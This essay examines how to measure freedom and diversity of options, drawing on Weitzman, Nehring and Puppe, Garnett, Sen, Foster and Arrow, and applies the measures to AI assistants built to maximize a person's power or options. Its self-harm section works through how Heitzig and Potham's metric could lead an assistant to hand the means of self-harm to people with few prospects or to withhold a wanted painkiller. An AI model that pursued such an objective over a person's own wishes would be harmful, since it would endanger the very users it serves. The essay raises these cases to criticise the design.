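The economist Martin Weitzman suggested a measure in 1992 that uses numerical distances between options. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001), in *The Measurement of Diversity*, state it as follows. A single option has a diversity V of 0, and for any larger set A,

V(A) = the largest value, over all options a in A, of V(A without a) + d(a)

where d(a) is the distance from a to the nearest of the other options. Suppose the two cars are 1 unit apart, the blue car is 4 units from a blue train, and the red car, which differs from the train in colour too, is 5 units from it. The two cars have a diversity of 1, and the blue car and the train have a diversity of 4. For all three vehicles, taking out the blue car leaves a pair that are 5 units apart, and the blue car is 1 unit from the nearer of them, which makes 6. Taking out either of the others gives 5, so the diversity of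 the three is 6.

In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman (1993) applied the measure to the fifteen species of wild crane, with distances based on differences in their DNA. The hooded crane is 7 units from the Eurasian crane and 388 from the black crowned crane, so losing either the hooded or the Eurasian crane would reduce diversity only a little if the other survived. Weitzman separates diversity from how beautiful or majestic a crane is. But cranes also differ in build and behaviour, and Weitzman chose genetic distances mainly because scientists had already measured them. Garnett allows that biologists may have objective reasons to prefer one classification of species to another. It is much less clear what we would measure to determine the distance between nursing and carpentry.

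In *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, Bervoets and Gravel (2006) doubt that experts could agree on exactly how dissimilar even two animals are. Most biologists would accept that a chimpanzee and a bee are more dissimilar than a trout and a salmon, but probably not that they are exactly twice as dissimilar. Bervoets and Gravel therefore use only judgments about which pairs are more dissimilar than others, and rank sets by their two most dissimilar members. This requires less agreement, but it ignores every other option. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, having just those two is as good as also having a bicycle and a car, which they admit is counterintuitive. Van Hees objects that a similar rule would give people who may express only the most extreme political opinions as much freedom of speech as people who may also express moderate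 ones.

Agreeing on the distances would not settle how to rank sets either. Van Hees tried several ways of measuring how far a new option is from a whole set, and each conflicted with plausible principles. Take holidays in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and measure the distance from a new holiday to the nearest one in the set. Suppose that single options tie, and that when two sets tie, a new option adds more to the set it is further from. Suppose also that a set which is already ahead stays ahead if the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. Then:

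1. {1 week} and {4 weeks} tie. Three weeks is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}.
2. Two weeks is one week from the nearest holiday in both of these sets, so adding it preserves the order, and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
3. If we instead add two weeks first, {2, 4} beats {1, 2}.
4. Three weeks is one week from the nearest holiday in both of these sets, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts line 2.

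Adding up the distances to all the options avoids the contradiction but rewards near-copies of existing options. Suppose someone can already take a 7-day or a 21-day holiday. The total distance from these is 7 + 7 = 14 for a 14-day holiday and 1 + 15 = 16 for a 6-day holiday. The 6-day holiday would add more freedom, although it is only one day shorter than a holiday the person can already take. Weitzman's measure avoids the contradiction because it satisfies only a weaker independence condition.

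### Adding up attributes

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start from the attributes that make options alike. Each attribute f has a weight λ (lambda), and the diversity of a set S is

v(S) = Σ λ(f), summed over every attribute f that at least one option in S has

An attribute counts only once, however many options share it. Suppose the train is blue, and the relevant attributes are being a car, being a train, being blue and being red. The ranking of the two pairs depends on the weights:

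| Option set | Car and train 4 each, colours 1 each | Car and train 1 each, colours 4 each |
|---|---|---|
| Blue car, red car | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| Blue car, blue train | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |

The first column of weights matches the usual judgment about commuting. It also explains why Pattanaik and Xu suspected the independence axiom. A red car adds 5 to a set containing only the blue train, because it is both the first car and the first red thing, but only 1 to a set containing just the blue car. The second column reverses the ranking and would suit someone buying a toy for a child who is fascinated by colours. Each vehicle alone scores 5 on both sets of weights, so the reversal does not come from rating one vehicle above another.

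Counting options is a special case of this formula. If each option has a single attribute, with a weight of 1, and no two options share an attribute, then v(S) is the number of options in S. Someone who counts options is therefore using particular attribute weights, even if she has never thought about them.

One option's distance from another is the total weight of the attributes that the first has and the second lacks. The first column gives the distances of 1, 4 and 5 used above. But distances can leave out information that the attributes contain. If a set already contains the red car and the blue train, the blue car has no new attribute, so it adds nothing to v(S), while Weitzman's formula adds 1 for it. In some cases no formula based on distances could capture the missing information. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, describe two sets of four options. Within each set, every pair differs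 in exactly two of four yes-or-no features. One set offers a choice on all four features, but in the other all the options are the same on one of them.

This extra information requires a very large number of decisions. Any group of alternatives might share an attribute, so Ana's eleven alternatives could have up to 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 relevant attributes, compared with at most 110 distances. Nehring and Puppe reduce the number by assuming that the attributes follow a pattern, such as a scale or a family tree. Someone still has to decide which pattern fits and how much each attribute matters.

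### Who decides what is similar

Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity is a matter of objective judgment or social norms. For example, we can judge whether two political parties are similar by comparing them on important issues such as tax, education and defence. But people disagree about which issues are important. Two parties that agree on all of these and differ only over abortion may seem interchangeable to one voter and opposites to another.

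Garnett argues that every judgment of similarity between actions depends on practical interests. We could sort careers by the first letter of their names, which would group poets with pitchers and separate pitchers from shortstops. This sorting is consistent, and we reject it only because nothing we care about depends on the first letter of a job's name.

Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists would judge the similarity of options by different features. Suppose one option set contains a nursing job in the city and a nursing job on the coast, and another contains the city nursing job and a carpentry job in the city. This is like the example of the cars and the train, with place instead of colour. A desire theorist would say that the two nursing jobs offer more variety if Ana cares mainly about where she lives. A list theorist would sort jobs by the kinds of good they involve, so nursing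 and carpentry would offer more variety if caring for people and making things well are separate entries on the list. A hedonist would compare how the jobs feel. The two nursing jobs would offer little variety if nursing feels much the same anywhere, and the two city jobs would offer little if life in the city is so lonely that every job there feels alike.

Two equally pleasant lives are equally good on hedonism, however different they feel, so a hedonist has no obvious reason to want variety. Garnett offers a reason that all three theorists can accept, which is that we can be wrong about how good an option is. If the blue car turns out to be a mistake, a train is a better fallback than a red car, because whatever is wrong with the blue car is probably wrong with the red one too. On this view, two options are similar if one is likely to disappoint when the other does. If Ana can't stand the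 sight of blood, she will be unhappy in both nursing jobs, which matters to the hedonist. If she discovers that she wants to live by the sea, both city jobs become worse on the desire theory.

Nehring and Puppe note that their framework can be interpreted in terms of option value, so the attribute weights can also represent this kind of insurance. Suppose exactly one attribute will matter to a traveller, with a 40% chance that it is being a car, 40% that it is being a train, and 10% for each colour. The blue car and the train then give her a 90% chance of having something suitable, while the two cars give her only 60%. These chances are the scores in the first column of the table divided by ten. The weights are now predictions about what will matter to her, so to set them we need both a theory of what makes her life go well and evidence about her.

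### Spread in an AI system's description of the world

The variance that Du and colleagues used in place of empowerment does take account of distance, unlike empowerment, but it measures the distance between descriptions of states. Suppose a system describes jobs by yearly pay in pounds and travel time in minutes. One job pays £24,000 and is 20 minutes away, a second pays £100 more and is just as near, and a third pays the same as the first but is 90 minutes away. If a person is equally likely to end up in either of two jobs, the variance is a quarter of the squared distance between them. The variance is 100² ÷ 4 = 2,500 for the first and second jobs, and 70² ÷ 4 = 1,225 for the first and third. An assistant maximizing variance would therefore favor a trivial difference in pay over a large difference in travel time. If the designer records pay in thousands of pounds instead, the first figure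 falls to 0.0025 and the ranking reverses.

A designer who notices the problem can rescale the units, but must then decide how many pounds matter as much as a minute. This decision is harder to see when a system learns its own way of describing outcomes. If it compares camera images, letters offering and refusing Ana a place may differ by a few hundred pixels, while a red car and a blue car differ by many thousands.

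Heitzig and Potham's metric uses no distances, but it can account for variety if the possible goals overlap. When outcomes are certain and we ignore delay, the sum inside their logarithm is the number of goals that at least one of the person's options would attain. This is Nehring and Puppe's formula with a weight of 1 for each goal. Suppose the goals are to travel by car, by train, in something blue and in something red. The blue car and the train then attain three goals between them, and so do the two cars. Adding the goal of reading on the way, which only the train allows, puts the blue car and the train ahead. Adding instead the goal of finding one's car easily in a crowded car park, which only the red car serves, puts the two cars ahead. Whoever lists the goals therefore also decides which options are similar, even though the metric treats all listed goals equally.

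### Garnett's problem

This dependence on values is awkward for anyone who wants a measure of freedom because it is neutral. Garnett sets out three claims that all seem true but are hard to hold together:

- Neutrality gives us reasons to value freedom non-specifically, without judging which particular options are good.
- The non-specific value of an option set depends on how varied it is.
- Judgments of variety depend on values.

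A defender of plain counting would deny the second claim, and could do so by saying that variety only affects the value of particular options. Beans, for example, are worth less to someone who has eaten nothing else for a month. Garnett answers that very similar things can become more valuable together, as they do for collectors. More importantly, the reasons for neutrality favour variety. A state that allowed only heterosexual marriage but offered licences in many fonts and layouts would provide plenty of options but do almost nothing for people with a different idea of a good life. Nor would anyone learn much from seeing which fonts couples chose.

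Adding more options can seem to add almost no value when the options are alike. Garnett compares a fridge holding fifty identical cans of Coke with one holding five hundred, when you may take one can. You have more options with the second fridge, but little or no reason to prefer it. Even a slight preference for it might come from variety, since its cans are in more places.

Carter tried to explain such cases with quantity alone. If you can already buy one washing powder, a second brand that works identically adds only the option of taking a different box off the shelf, not the option of washing your clothes. On this account, twenty-one brands need not give you three times as much freedom as seven, and a physical measure roughly tracks variety without anyone judging similarity. Carter's own formula doesn't give this result, because it multiplies brands as it multiplied David's bus seats.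 Garnett raises an objection that would hold even if Carter revised the formula. Suppose one restaurant lists fifty varieties of wine and another lists fifty merlots, all of the same strength, price and bottle size. The first list is clearly more varied, but drinking a Chianti moves matter around in much the same way as drinking a merlot. To rule out later effects, such as acquiring new tastes, Garnett suggests imagining that the drinkers are prisoners choosing their last drink before execution.

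Garnett considers three ways out of the problem. One is to accept value-laden judgments of variety, on the ground that our reasons for neutrality aren't strong enough to exclude them. People who disagree about what is valuable often agree about what is similar, which makes this position more attractive than it sounds. Two people may agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion, yet disagree bitterly about which is better to have. Garnett also imagines a dictator who has permitted only approved activities and then allows a wide range of others. The dictator decides what counts as a wide range, but the change is still almost certainly a large gain for people with different values.

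This agreement about similarity probably covers most comparisons that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists would make for Ana. They can all see that nursing and carpentry differ more than two clerical jobs in one office do, even if they disagree about the city and coast jobs. But the agreement depends on people having similar interests, and an AI system's description of the world need not reflect those interests. The designers would have to check that the system classifies the same differences as small that people do.

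Another response is to exclude judgments of variety and measure only quantity. This is the most neutral option, but it would count the fifty fonts for as much as fifty ways of life. Garnett prefers to give some weight to variety, because we have good reasons for how we divide up the world, and some to quantity, because our divisions might be wrong. His three-part assessment therefore includes both, alongside the value of specific freedoms.

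Garnett doesn't give a formula for combining the three, and small changes in the weights can have large effects. Suppose we score each fridge by the number of different drinks in it plus w times the number of cans. A fridge with 500 identical cans scores 1 + 500w, and one with 50 different drinks scores 50 + 50w. The fridge of identical cans scores higher if w is more than about 0.11. Anyone who finds that absurd has to keep w low, but then quantity can do little to correct a mistaken judgment of similarity. Counting the cans also depends on a judgment of similarity, just as counting David's bus seats did.

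## Bad and worthless options

Garnett's two fridges hold only drinkable cans, but a plain count would also rank a fridge holding 500 cans of poison as high as one holding 500 cans of Coke. Amartya Sen raised this problem in response to Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Someone whose only options are bad, awful and dismal has as many options as someone whose options are great, terrific and wonderful, but it seems absurd to call them equally free. If each had only one option, we could at least say that neither had any choice, but here each has three.

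We could accept the tie and keep counting every option, count only options that are good enough, or subtract bad options from the total. If each option is worth one point, Sen's two sets score 3 and 3 on a plain count, 0 and 3 with a threshold, and −3 and 3 with subtraction. The threshold resolves only part of the objection, because three barely acceptable jobs would still tie with three wonderful ones.

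### Bad, or just worse than something else

An option can be worthless because it is bad, or because the person already has a better one. Gustafsson quotes Sen's example of a second car much like the first except for a defective gear box. It may be quite a good car, but someone who has the first car has no reason to choose it. Gustafsson argues that adding an option can't make a person's freedom of choice more valuable for its own sake if any rational person would rank the new option below one already available.

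If we stop counting such options, Sen's two sets still tie. Any rational person would presumably rank the bad option above the awful and dismal ones, so only the bad option would count in that set, and only the wonderful one would count in the other. To separate the sets, we have to compare their options with a fixed standard, not just with each other. The philosopher Joseph Raz used such a standard when he held, as Gustafsson reports, that options contribute to the value of autonomy only if they are sufficiently good.

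### Where each theory puts zero

A standard of this kind needs a zero point, and each theory of well-being puts it in a different place. For a hedonist, the natural zero is an experience no better or worse than having none, as in dreamless sleep. For a desire theorist, it is an outcome the person is indifferent to, and the outcomes she is averse to fall below it. For a list theorist, it is an outcome with none of the listed goods or bads, or one in which they cancel out.

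Suppose Elif has a free week. She could swim the English Channel, which she has wanted to do since childhood, although the cold and nausea would outweigh all the pleasure it ever brought her, including her pride afterwards. She could watch undemanding television, which she would enjoy and would quite like to do. Or she could read her late father's letters and learn that he never loved her, which would make her miserable and which she would much rather not know. The list theorist in this table has only knowledge and achievement on the list:

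| Elif's week | Hedonist | Desire theorist | List theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming the Channel | below zero | above zero | above zero |
| Watching television | above zero | above zero | zero |
| Reading the letters | below zero | below zero | above zero |

One option set contains the swim and the letters, and a second contains only the television. If all three theorists rank the sets by counting only options above zero, they reach different rankings. The hedonist ranks the second set higher, by 1 to 0. The list theorist ranks the first set higher, by 2 to 0. The desire theorist counts one option in each set and ranks them equally.

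An assistant could try to stay out of this dispute by excluding an option only if no theory places it above zero. This rule would exclude a month of pointless agony and keep all three of Elif's options. The assistant could instead count an option only if every theory places it above zero, which would leave Elif with none. The first rule seems more natural for someone who wants to be neutral, but it excludes less as we admit more theories, because somebody's list of goods may include endurance or obedience.

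The zero points also don't help much with ordinary choices. Ana's dullest clerical job is probably better than dreamless sleep, so a threshold that excluded it would have to be well above zero, and none of the theories specifies how far. Using her present life as the threshold would be simple but perverse. If her life got worse, her count would rise because more of her options would be improvements on it.

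### Freedoms of negative value

Subtracting bad options requires a zero point too, and it can count a restriction as a gain in freedom. Suppose Ben can now choose between two decent jobs and the one that will ruin his health. If we subtract bad options from good ones, he scores 2 − 1 = 1. If somebody then bars him from the ruinous job, his score rises to 2. Barring him from it may well be good for him, but it is odd to say it gives him more freedom.

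Carter argues that a measure of freedom generates a paradox if it treats particular freedoms as valuable, disvaluable or neither. Ben's case is a simple example. Kramer avoids the paradox by treating each freedom as either valuable or not valuable. Suppose Kramer's measure gives valuable freedoms weights above 1 and all others a weight of 1. The ruinous job then adds a little to Ben's total, as does any pointless movement he is free to make, and barring him from the job can't make him freer.

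Carter thinks this two-way sorting is artificial. Awkwardly, the scale distinguishes finely among valuable freedoms but treats the freedom to wiggle one's toes and the freedom to drink bleach the same. Kramer does not object to threefold distinctions in general, since he divides what people can and can't do into freedoms, unfreedoms and mere inabilities, which are limits that no other person has caused (Kramer 2010).

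On Carter's value-free measure, Ben is freer with the ruinous job than without it, so anyone who wants to keep him out of it has to argue that he would be better off with slightly less freedom. This makes the case clearer, but Sen's two sets are tied again. Gustafsson's argument counts against subtraction even if we measure the value of freedom instead of its amount, because he finds it implausible that removing options could by itself make someone's freedom of choice more valuable for its own sake. If Ben is better off without the ruinous job, that is because he might have taken it.

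### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen's *capability approach* assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. According to Foster, Sen defines capabilities as the real freedoms people have to achieve what they "value and have reason to value". As a rule for excluding options, this phrase removes any option that the person either does not value or has no reason to value.

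Supporters of all three theories can accept this wording because it doesn't specify the reasons. A hedonist will say that Elif's own good gives her no reason to value the swim, while a desire theorist will say that her lifelong wish is reason enough. Applying the wording to her case therefore requires first choosing between hedonism and the desire theory.

A person who applies the tests herself may exclude an option because she has lost it. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, describes Bob, who prefers being a doctor to being a farmer. A new government closes every medical school, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we count only the option he likes best, the closures at first remove the one option that counts. Once his preferences have changed, they seem to have removed nothing that counts.

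Several economists and philosophers have therefore suggested using the preferences it would be reasonable for a person to have, so that medicine could still count for Bob. Costella describes the difficulties. If an outside standard determines what is reasonable, such as an objective theory or the preferences common in Bob's society, people will disagree about the standard. If Bob's own deeper values determine it, he has to know what they are and how his options rank under each, and anyone else has to find this out from him. An assistant that applied either test to Ana's options would be making the kind of judgment a goal-agnostic design was supposed to avoid. Sen accepts that some such judgment is necessary, and calls the weighting of capabilities "inescapably evaluational".

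An option that fails both tests can still matter. Costella follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in arguing that people need alternatives they can reject in order to express what they care about through their choices. For example, a judge who turns down a bribe shows her honesty in a way she couldn't if nobody were able to offer her one. She neither values taking the bribe nor has reason to, but if we exclude it from her options, we overlook what makes her refusal significant.

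### Can people just ignore bad options?

Going by Foster's discussion of how people end up with an outcome, an extra option can't leave a person with a worse outcome if she always picks the best option in her set and choosing is no burden to her. A defender of plain counting relies on both conditions in replying that bad options do no harm because people can ignore them. If the option is picked at random, adding a below-average one lowers the value she can expect. If an enemy picks, she gets the worst option in the set.

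Most people have a good deal of control over their outcomes but can make mistakes. Suppose Ben's only option is a decent job that is worth 10 to him. He then gains the option of a ruinous job worth −1,000, and there is a 1% chance that he will misread a contract and end up in it. His expected value falls from 10 to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. Ben can't protect himself by deciding to ignore the ruinous job, because he would end up in it by mistake. He might also be tempted to take it.

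Heitzig and Potham's metric takes mistakes into account, which is why it can favour fewer options. If each option is its own goal and ζ = 2, the system would offer about 19 options to someone who is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as each other option. She would then get what she wanted only about 53% of the time. The number of options offered does not depend on how bad the other options are. Ending up in a ruinous life by mistake lowers her power by no more than ending up in a pleasant life she did not choose, provided the ruinous life leaves her with as much power later.

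A more basic problem with the reply is that counting an option that is harmless to have can still harm the person, because the assistant may pursue it instead of one she could use. Suppose Ana's assistant has time for one more task tonight. It could apply for a nursing course that she might well want to take, or it could secure two offers of work that would ruin her health. Ana could easily ignore the two offers, but if the assistant counts them, it will secure them instead of applying for the course.

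### Self-harm in the power metric

Coverage and Neutrality apply to terrible outcomes as much as to good ones, so on Heitzig and Potham's metric, giving someone the means to injure herself raises her power at first. The system's only reason to withhold the means is that an injury could reduce her power later. Heitzig and Potham have not analysed the case formally, but they expect that the system would provide the means only if it estimated that she would most probably not harm herself. They expect it to be even less likely to provide the means of harming others, because the objective penalizes inequalities of power.

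We can use their formulas to see how this trade-off works. Take one person who can attain k goals for certain in each period, and set ξ and the corresponding parameters for time and risk to 1. The system then tries to minimize the sum of 1/k over present and future periods, with later periods counting for less. Suppose each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that all later periods together count for 9 times as much as the present one. Let the means of self-harm add one goal for one period, and suppose that using them would leave her with a single attainable goal from then on. If p is the probability that she uses them, then

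benefit now = 1/k − 1/(k + 1)

expected cost later = p × 9 × (1 − 1/k)

The system provides the means if the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens when

p < 1 / (9(k² − 1))

The limit is strict for someone with ten attainable goals, at about 0.11%, but rises to 3.7% for someone with two. For someone with only one, there is no limit, because she has no later power to lose. The system would give her the means of self-harm even if it were certain that she would use them. The metric therefore gives the least protection to people with very few prospects, who may be the most likely to harm themselves.

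The system must also estimate p without any assumptions about which goals the person actually has. It predicts other people's behaviour by averaging over all their possible goals. If it predicts her behaviour in the same way, with equal weight on each goal, it gives someone with ten ordinary goals and the goal of injuring herself a 1 in 11 chance of doing so. That is about 80 times the limit of 0.11%, so the system would withhold the means from practically everyone like her. Information that few people want to injure themselves could improve the prediction, and the system could still count all her goals equally when measuring her power. But it would then be using assumptions about what she is likely to want.

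The metric counts what an injury would prevent a person from doing later, but not how it would feel. Suppose Ana could take a drug that would give her a year of severe headaches without affecting her ability to study, work or travel. Taking it would not reduce her later power, so making it available to her would raise her score, however likely she was to take it. A hedonist would want to keep it from her, as would a desire theorist if Ana does not want the headaches, and any list theorist who counts pain as bad. Severe pain usually limits what people can do, so the metric will often favour the right decision, but only because of those limits.

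Maximizing reachable outcomes can also favour withholding something good. Suppose a patient is in constant pain but can still get about, and the only effective painkiller would make her too drowsy to leave the house. The system has a reason to keep the painkiller from her, because taking it would reduce her power. The metric also treats paying the deposit for Ana's music college like an injury, because she would attain one goal but lose the ability to attain many others. It does so because it leaves out how good each would be for her.

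## Weighting options by preferences, and whose preferences to use

A metric that ignores what people want can favour keeping a painkiller from a patient who badly wants it. Sen argued in 1991 that ignoring preferences is a mistake even if we only want to measure freedom. On this view, we can't tell how much freedom Ana's options give her until we know something about what she prefers, which is why three awful options seem to offer less freedom than three wonderful ones. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, divide measures of freedom into those that use preferences and those that don't, such as a plain count of options. Anyone who uses preferences has to decide whose to use and how confident to be about what they are.

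### When we know what the person prefers

Economists usually value a set of options by its best member, and call this value the set's *indirect utility*. For two option sets A and B,

A ≽ B if and only if A contains an option that the person likes at least as much as everything in B

If Ana likes music best, the college beats her eleven alternatives. If she likes nursing more than music, the eleven beat the college, but nursing alone would beat it just as well. In both cases, the options she wouldn't choose add nothing.

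Foster derives this ranking from axioms that differ from those for counting in two main ways. Single options rank as the person ranks them, instead of all tying. The ranking must also satisfy *composition*: if A offers at least as much freedom as each of B and D, it offers at least as much as B and D combined. Suppose Ana likes music at least as much as either nursing or carpentry. Music alone then offers her at least as much freedom as a choice between nursing and carpentry. Counting violates composition because it ties one option with each of two others but ranks it below the pair.

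Foster imagines Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Her indirect utility is the same whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of dozens. Most people would probably say that she has more freedom when dozens are open. Yet if we know for certain that she will choose engineering, it is hard to say how the other careers benefit her.

Sen's own ranking from 1991 gives some weight to unchosen options. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if we can pair every option in B with a different option in A that the person likes at least as much. Jill is then freer with the dozens of options, because engineering can be paired with one of them, but a set containing only engineering has too few options to pair with them all. But if Ana likes music best, Sen's rule ranks neither of her sets above the other. The college offers too few options to pair with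 the eleven alternatives, and she likes none of the alternatives as much as music. Foster reports that the rule leaves about 15% of comparisons unranked when there are five possible options and the person ranks them without ties. The unranked comparisons always include cases like Ana's, in which one excellent option is compared with several worse ones.

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule that compares the best options first and counts options only to break ties. Under this rule, paying Ana's deposit is better if she likes music best, and Jill still ranks higher with the dozens of options. Foster thinks such rules look ad hoc unless someone explains how an option can be valuable to a person who certainly won't choose it.

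### When we are unsure what the person prefers

Foster's own explanation is that Jill's preferences may not be settled. She might come to prefer teaching, and having both careers open means she could still choose it. Foster therefore compares sets of options on every preference the person might have when choosing. Set A offers more *effective freedom* than set B if A's best option is at least as good as B's on every such preference, and better on at least one.

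He illustrates this with Kamala, who judges Bollywood films by their dance scenes and fight scenes. On some nights she loves dancing and dislikes fights, and on others the reverse:

| Film | Value on a dance night | Value on a fight night |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

With the dancing film and the fighting film, she can get 5 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night. With the dancing film and the balanced one, she can get 5 and 0. The first pair therefore offers more effective freedom, even though the number of options is the same. Adding the balanced film to the first pair would not increase her effective freedom, because she would never choose it. The measure favors variety here without requiring anyone to judge how similar the films are, because her possible preferences determine which differences matter.

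Effective freedom can't rank the dancing and balanced films against the balanced and fighting films, because the first pair is better on dance nights and the second on fight nights. According to Foster, the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a concept of freedom must rank all option sets if it is to have any practical meaning. In 1995 Arrow proposed a measure that does so by adding probabilities, as David Kreps had done in an earlier model:

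F(A) = Σ p × (value of the best option in A)

The sum runs over the preferences the person might have, and p is the probability of each. If dance nights and fight nights are equally likely, the dancing and balanced films score (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, and the balanced and fighting films score (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The dancing and fighting films score (5 + 3)/2 = 4.

Both measures assume that Kamala knows her mood when she picks a film. If she had to buy a ticket that morning, before she knew her mood, the balanced film would be the safe choice, and a cautious person might be glad to have it. Sen made this point about timing. Similarly, keeping eleven jobs and courses open until the autumn is worth much less to Ana if she still won't know by then which she wants.

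### How equal probabilities lead to counting

Arrow's measure can give exactly the same ranking as a plain count. Suppose nursing, carpentry and music are the only possible options. There are six ways to put them in order without ties. Give each order a probability of one sixth, and let an option be worth 3 if it comes first, 2 if it comes second and 1 if it comes last. The table gives the value of the best available option under each order:

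| Order, best first | Nursing only | Nursing and carpentry | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, carpentry, music | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nursing, music, carpentry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Carpentry, nursing, music | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Carpentry, music, nursing | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Music, nursing, carpentry | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Music, carpentry, nursing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 8/3 | 3 |

Swapping the names of the options would reorder the rows but not change the averages. Each option alone therefore scores 2, every pair scores 8/3, and all three together score 3. Foster gives a general argument of this kind, which also allows ties. Sets of the same size get the same score because the assumptions treat all options alike, and adding an option always raises the score because the new option is the best on some orders.

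If there are n possible options and no ties, a set of k options scores

F = k(n + 1)/(k + 1)

which is the average of the highest of k ranks drawn at random from 1 to n. For Ana, n is 12. The college scores 6.5 and her eleven alternatives score about 11.92, so the assistant keeps the savings.

Each additional option raises Ana's score on Arrow's measure by less than the one before, whereas it always raises a count by one. A second option adds about 2.17 to her score, but a twelfth adds only about 0.08. This affects which risks the assistant takes. Suppose it can give her three options for certain, or a 50% chance of all twelve and a 50% chance of just one. The gamble gives her 6.5 options on average, so an assistant maximizing the expected count takes it. On Arrow's measure, the three certain options score 9.75, which is higher than the gamble's (12 + 6.5)/2 = 9.25.

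Equal probabilities also don't lead to counting unless values depend only on rank. Suppose music is worth 9 instead of 3 to someone who likes it best, and nothing else changes. Music alone then scores (9 + 9 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/6 = 4, more than the 8/3 for nursing and carpentry together. Hedonists have a particularly strong objection to ranks, which leave out how much more pleasant one life would be than another.

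### Evenly spread preferences and ignorance

Taken literally, equal probability means that each option is equally likely to be a person's favourite. If Ana has twelve options and one is a job that would ruin her health, this would imply a 1 in 12 chance that she likes that job best. It also implies that her second choice is no more likely to be a near-copy of her favourite than a quite different option. Foster concludes that "unrealistic assumptions" are implicit in counting.

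A defender of counting can reply that the probabilities describe the assistant's ignorance, not Ana's preferences. If the assistant has no reason to think that she prefers nursing to music or the reverse, it should treat the two preferences as equally likely. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* allows the same two readings of its evenly spread rewards, as uncertainty about one person's aims or as a population with different aims. The ignorance reading is easier to defend, because some outcomes are far more popular than others and the population reading is therefore surely false.

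But not knowing the probabilities is different from believing they are equal. Foster considers someone with so little confidence in any one assignment of probabilities that she checks them all, and ranks set A at least as high as set B only if A scores at least as high under every assignment. This test produces the effective-freedom ranking, not the ranking by number of options. Music scores 3 against 2 for nursing and carpentry together if Ana certainly likes music best, but 1 against 3 if she certainly likes it least. An assistant that can't rule out either case can't rank the two sets. When every order of preference is possible, one set offers more effective freedom than another only if it contains everything in the other and something more.

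The assistant can use its ignorance of Ana's preferences to justify counting options only if it believes that the odds are 11 to 1 against music being her favourite. That is a fairly definite belief, and it depends on how the assistant divides up the options. If it splits the music college into twelve options and treats all 23 options as equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she likes some version of music best rises from 1/12 to 12/23.

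The defender could avoid probabilities by using another of Foster's measures, which counts the options that a set *effectively* includes. A set effectively includes an option if, under every possible preference, the set contains something at least as good. When every preference order is possible, a set effectively includes only its own members, so the measure becomes a plain count. But the possible preferences only determine which options to count, and give no reason to think that two effectively included options are worth more to Ana than a different single option.

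The assistant has to do something about the deposit tonight, and effective freedom doesn't determine what. But the assistant could ask her.

### Whose preferences

Arrow returned to these questions in *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), where he gave mild support to his own view of freedom as flexibility and examined the several meanings of "preference" in Sen's work. Which meaning we use can change what the assistant does. Suppose Ana now likes music best and we value options by rank. If we use her *present* preferences, the college scores 12 and the alternatives 11. If we use her *possible future* preferences, and half the people in her position stop liking music best, with music equally likely to fall to any other place in their order, the college scores 9 and the alternatives 11.5. If we use preferences *common in the population*, and 1 person in 100 likes music best, the college scores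 about 6.1 and the alternatives about 12. The assistant therefore pays the deposit only if it uses Ana's present preferences.

Using present preferences favours a desire theory that counts actual desires. The man who wants to count blades of grass gets full credit for being able to, however eccentric others find him. *Adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting to what they can get, also receive full credit. Pattanaik and Xu describe an orthodox society whose new laws give women the right to go out unescorted. One woman's husband will punish her if she does. She values staying at home at 100, going out unpunished at 40, and going out and being punished at 10. A second woman differs only in that she values going out unpunished at 120, and both women stay at home.

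Pattanaik and Xu think that the husband's threat actually violates only the second woman's right, though the first case also makes them uneasy because her preferences might change. Measuring freedom by indirect utility gives a parallel result, since removing the threat raises the second woman's score from 100 to 120 but leaves the first woman's at 100. If the first woman prefers to stay at home only because she has lived under such threats for years, her score doesn't rise because the threats shaped her preferences. A hedonist can't easily object, because if the first woman is content at home, hedonism counts her contentment however it came about.

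Counting her possible future preferences would give the threat some weight. If there is a 10% chance that she will come to feel as the second woman does, removing the threat adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to her score on Arrow's measure. This approach suits a desire theorist who cares about a person's desires over her whole life. A hedonist can also use it if people tend to learn from experience what they enjoy. But it offers the least protection to those who have adapted most completely, since they are the least likely to change their minds.

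Future preferences also depend on what the assistant does. If it pays Ana's deposit, she may spend three years among musicians and be glad it did. If it keeps the savings, she may become a nurse and be equally glad. If the assistant judged each choice by the preferences Ana would have after it, it could find each choice better than the other.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden (1982) and Pattanaik and Xu (1998) proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's situation. A reasonable woman might well want to go out alone, so the threat reduces both women's freedom, whatever they want now. Hardly any reasonable person would want poison or ruined health, so those options add nothing to freedom.

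One way to apply the idea is to count only the options that some reasonable person would choose from the set. Oddly, this count can fall when a person gains a better option. Suppose Ana can choose among three jobs, each of which some reasonable person would like best. If she gains a fourth that every reasonable person would prefer to the other three, her count falls from three to one. Effective freedom calculated over reasonable preferences avoids this, because a new option can never make the best available one worse.

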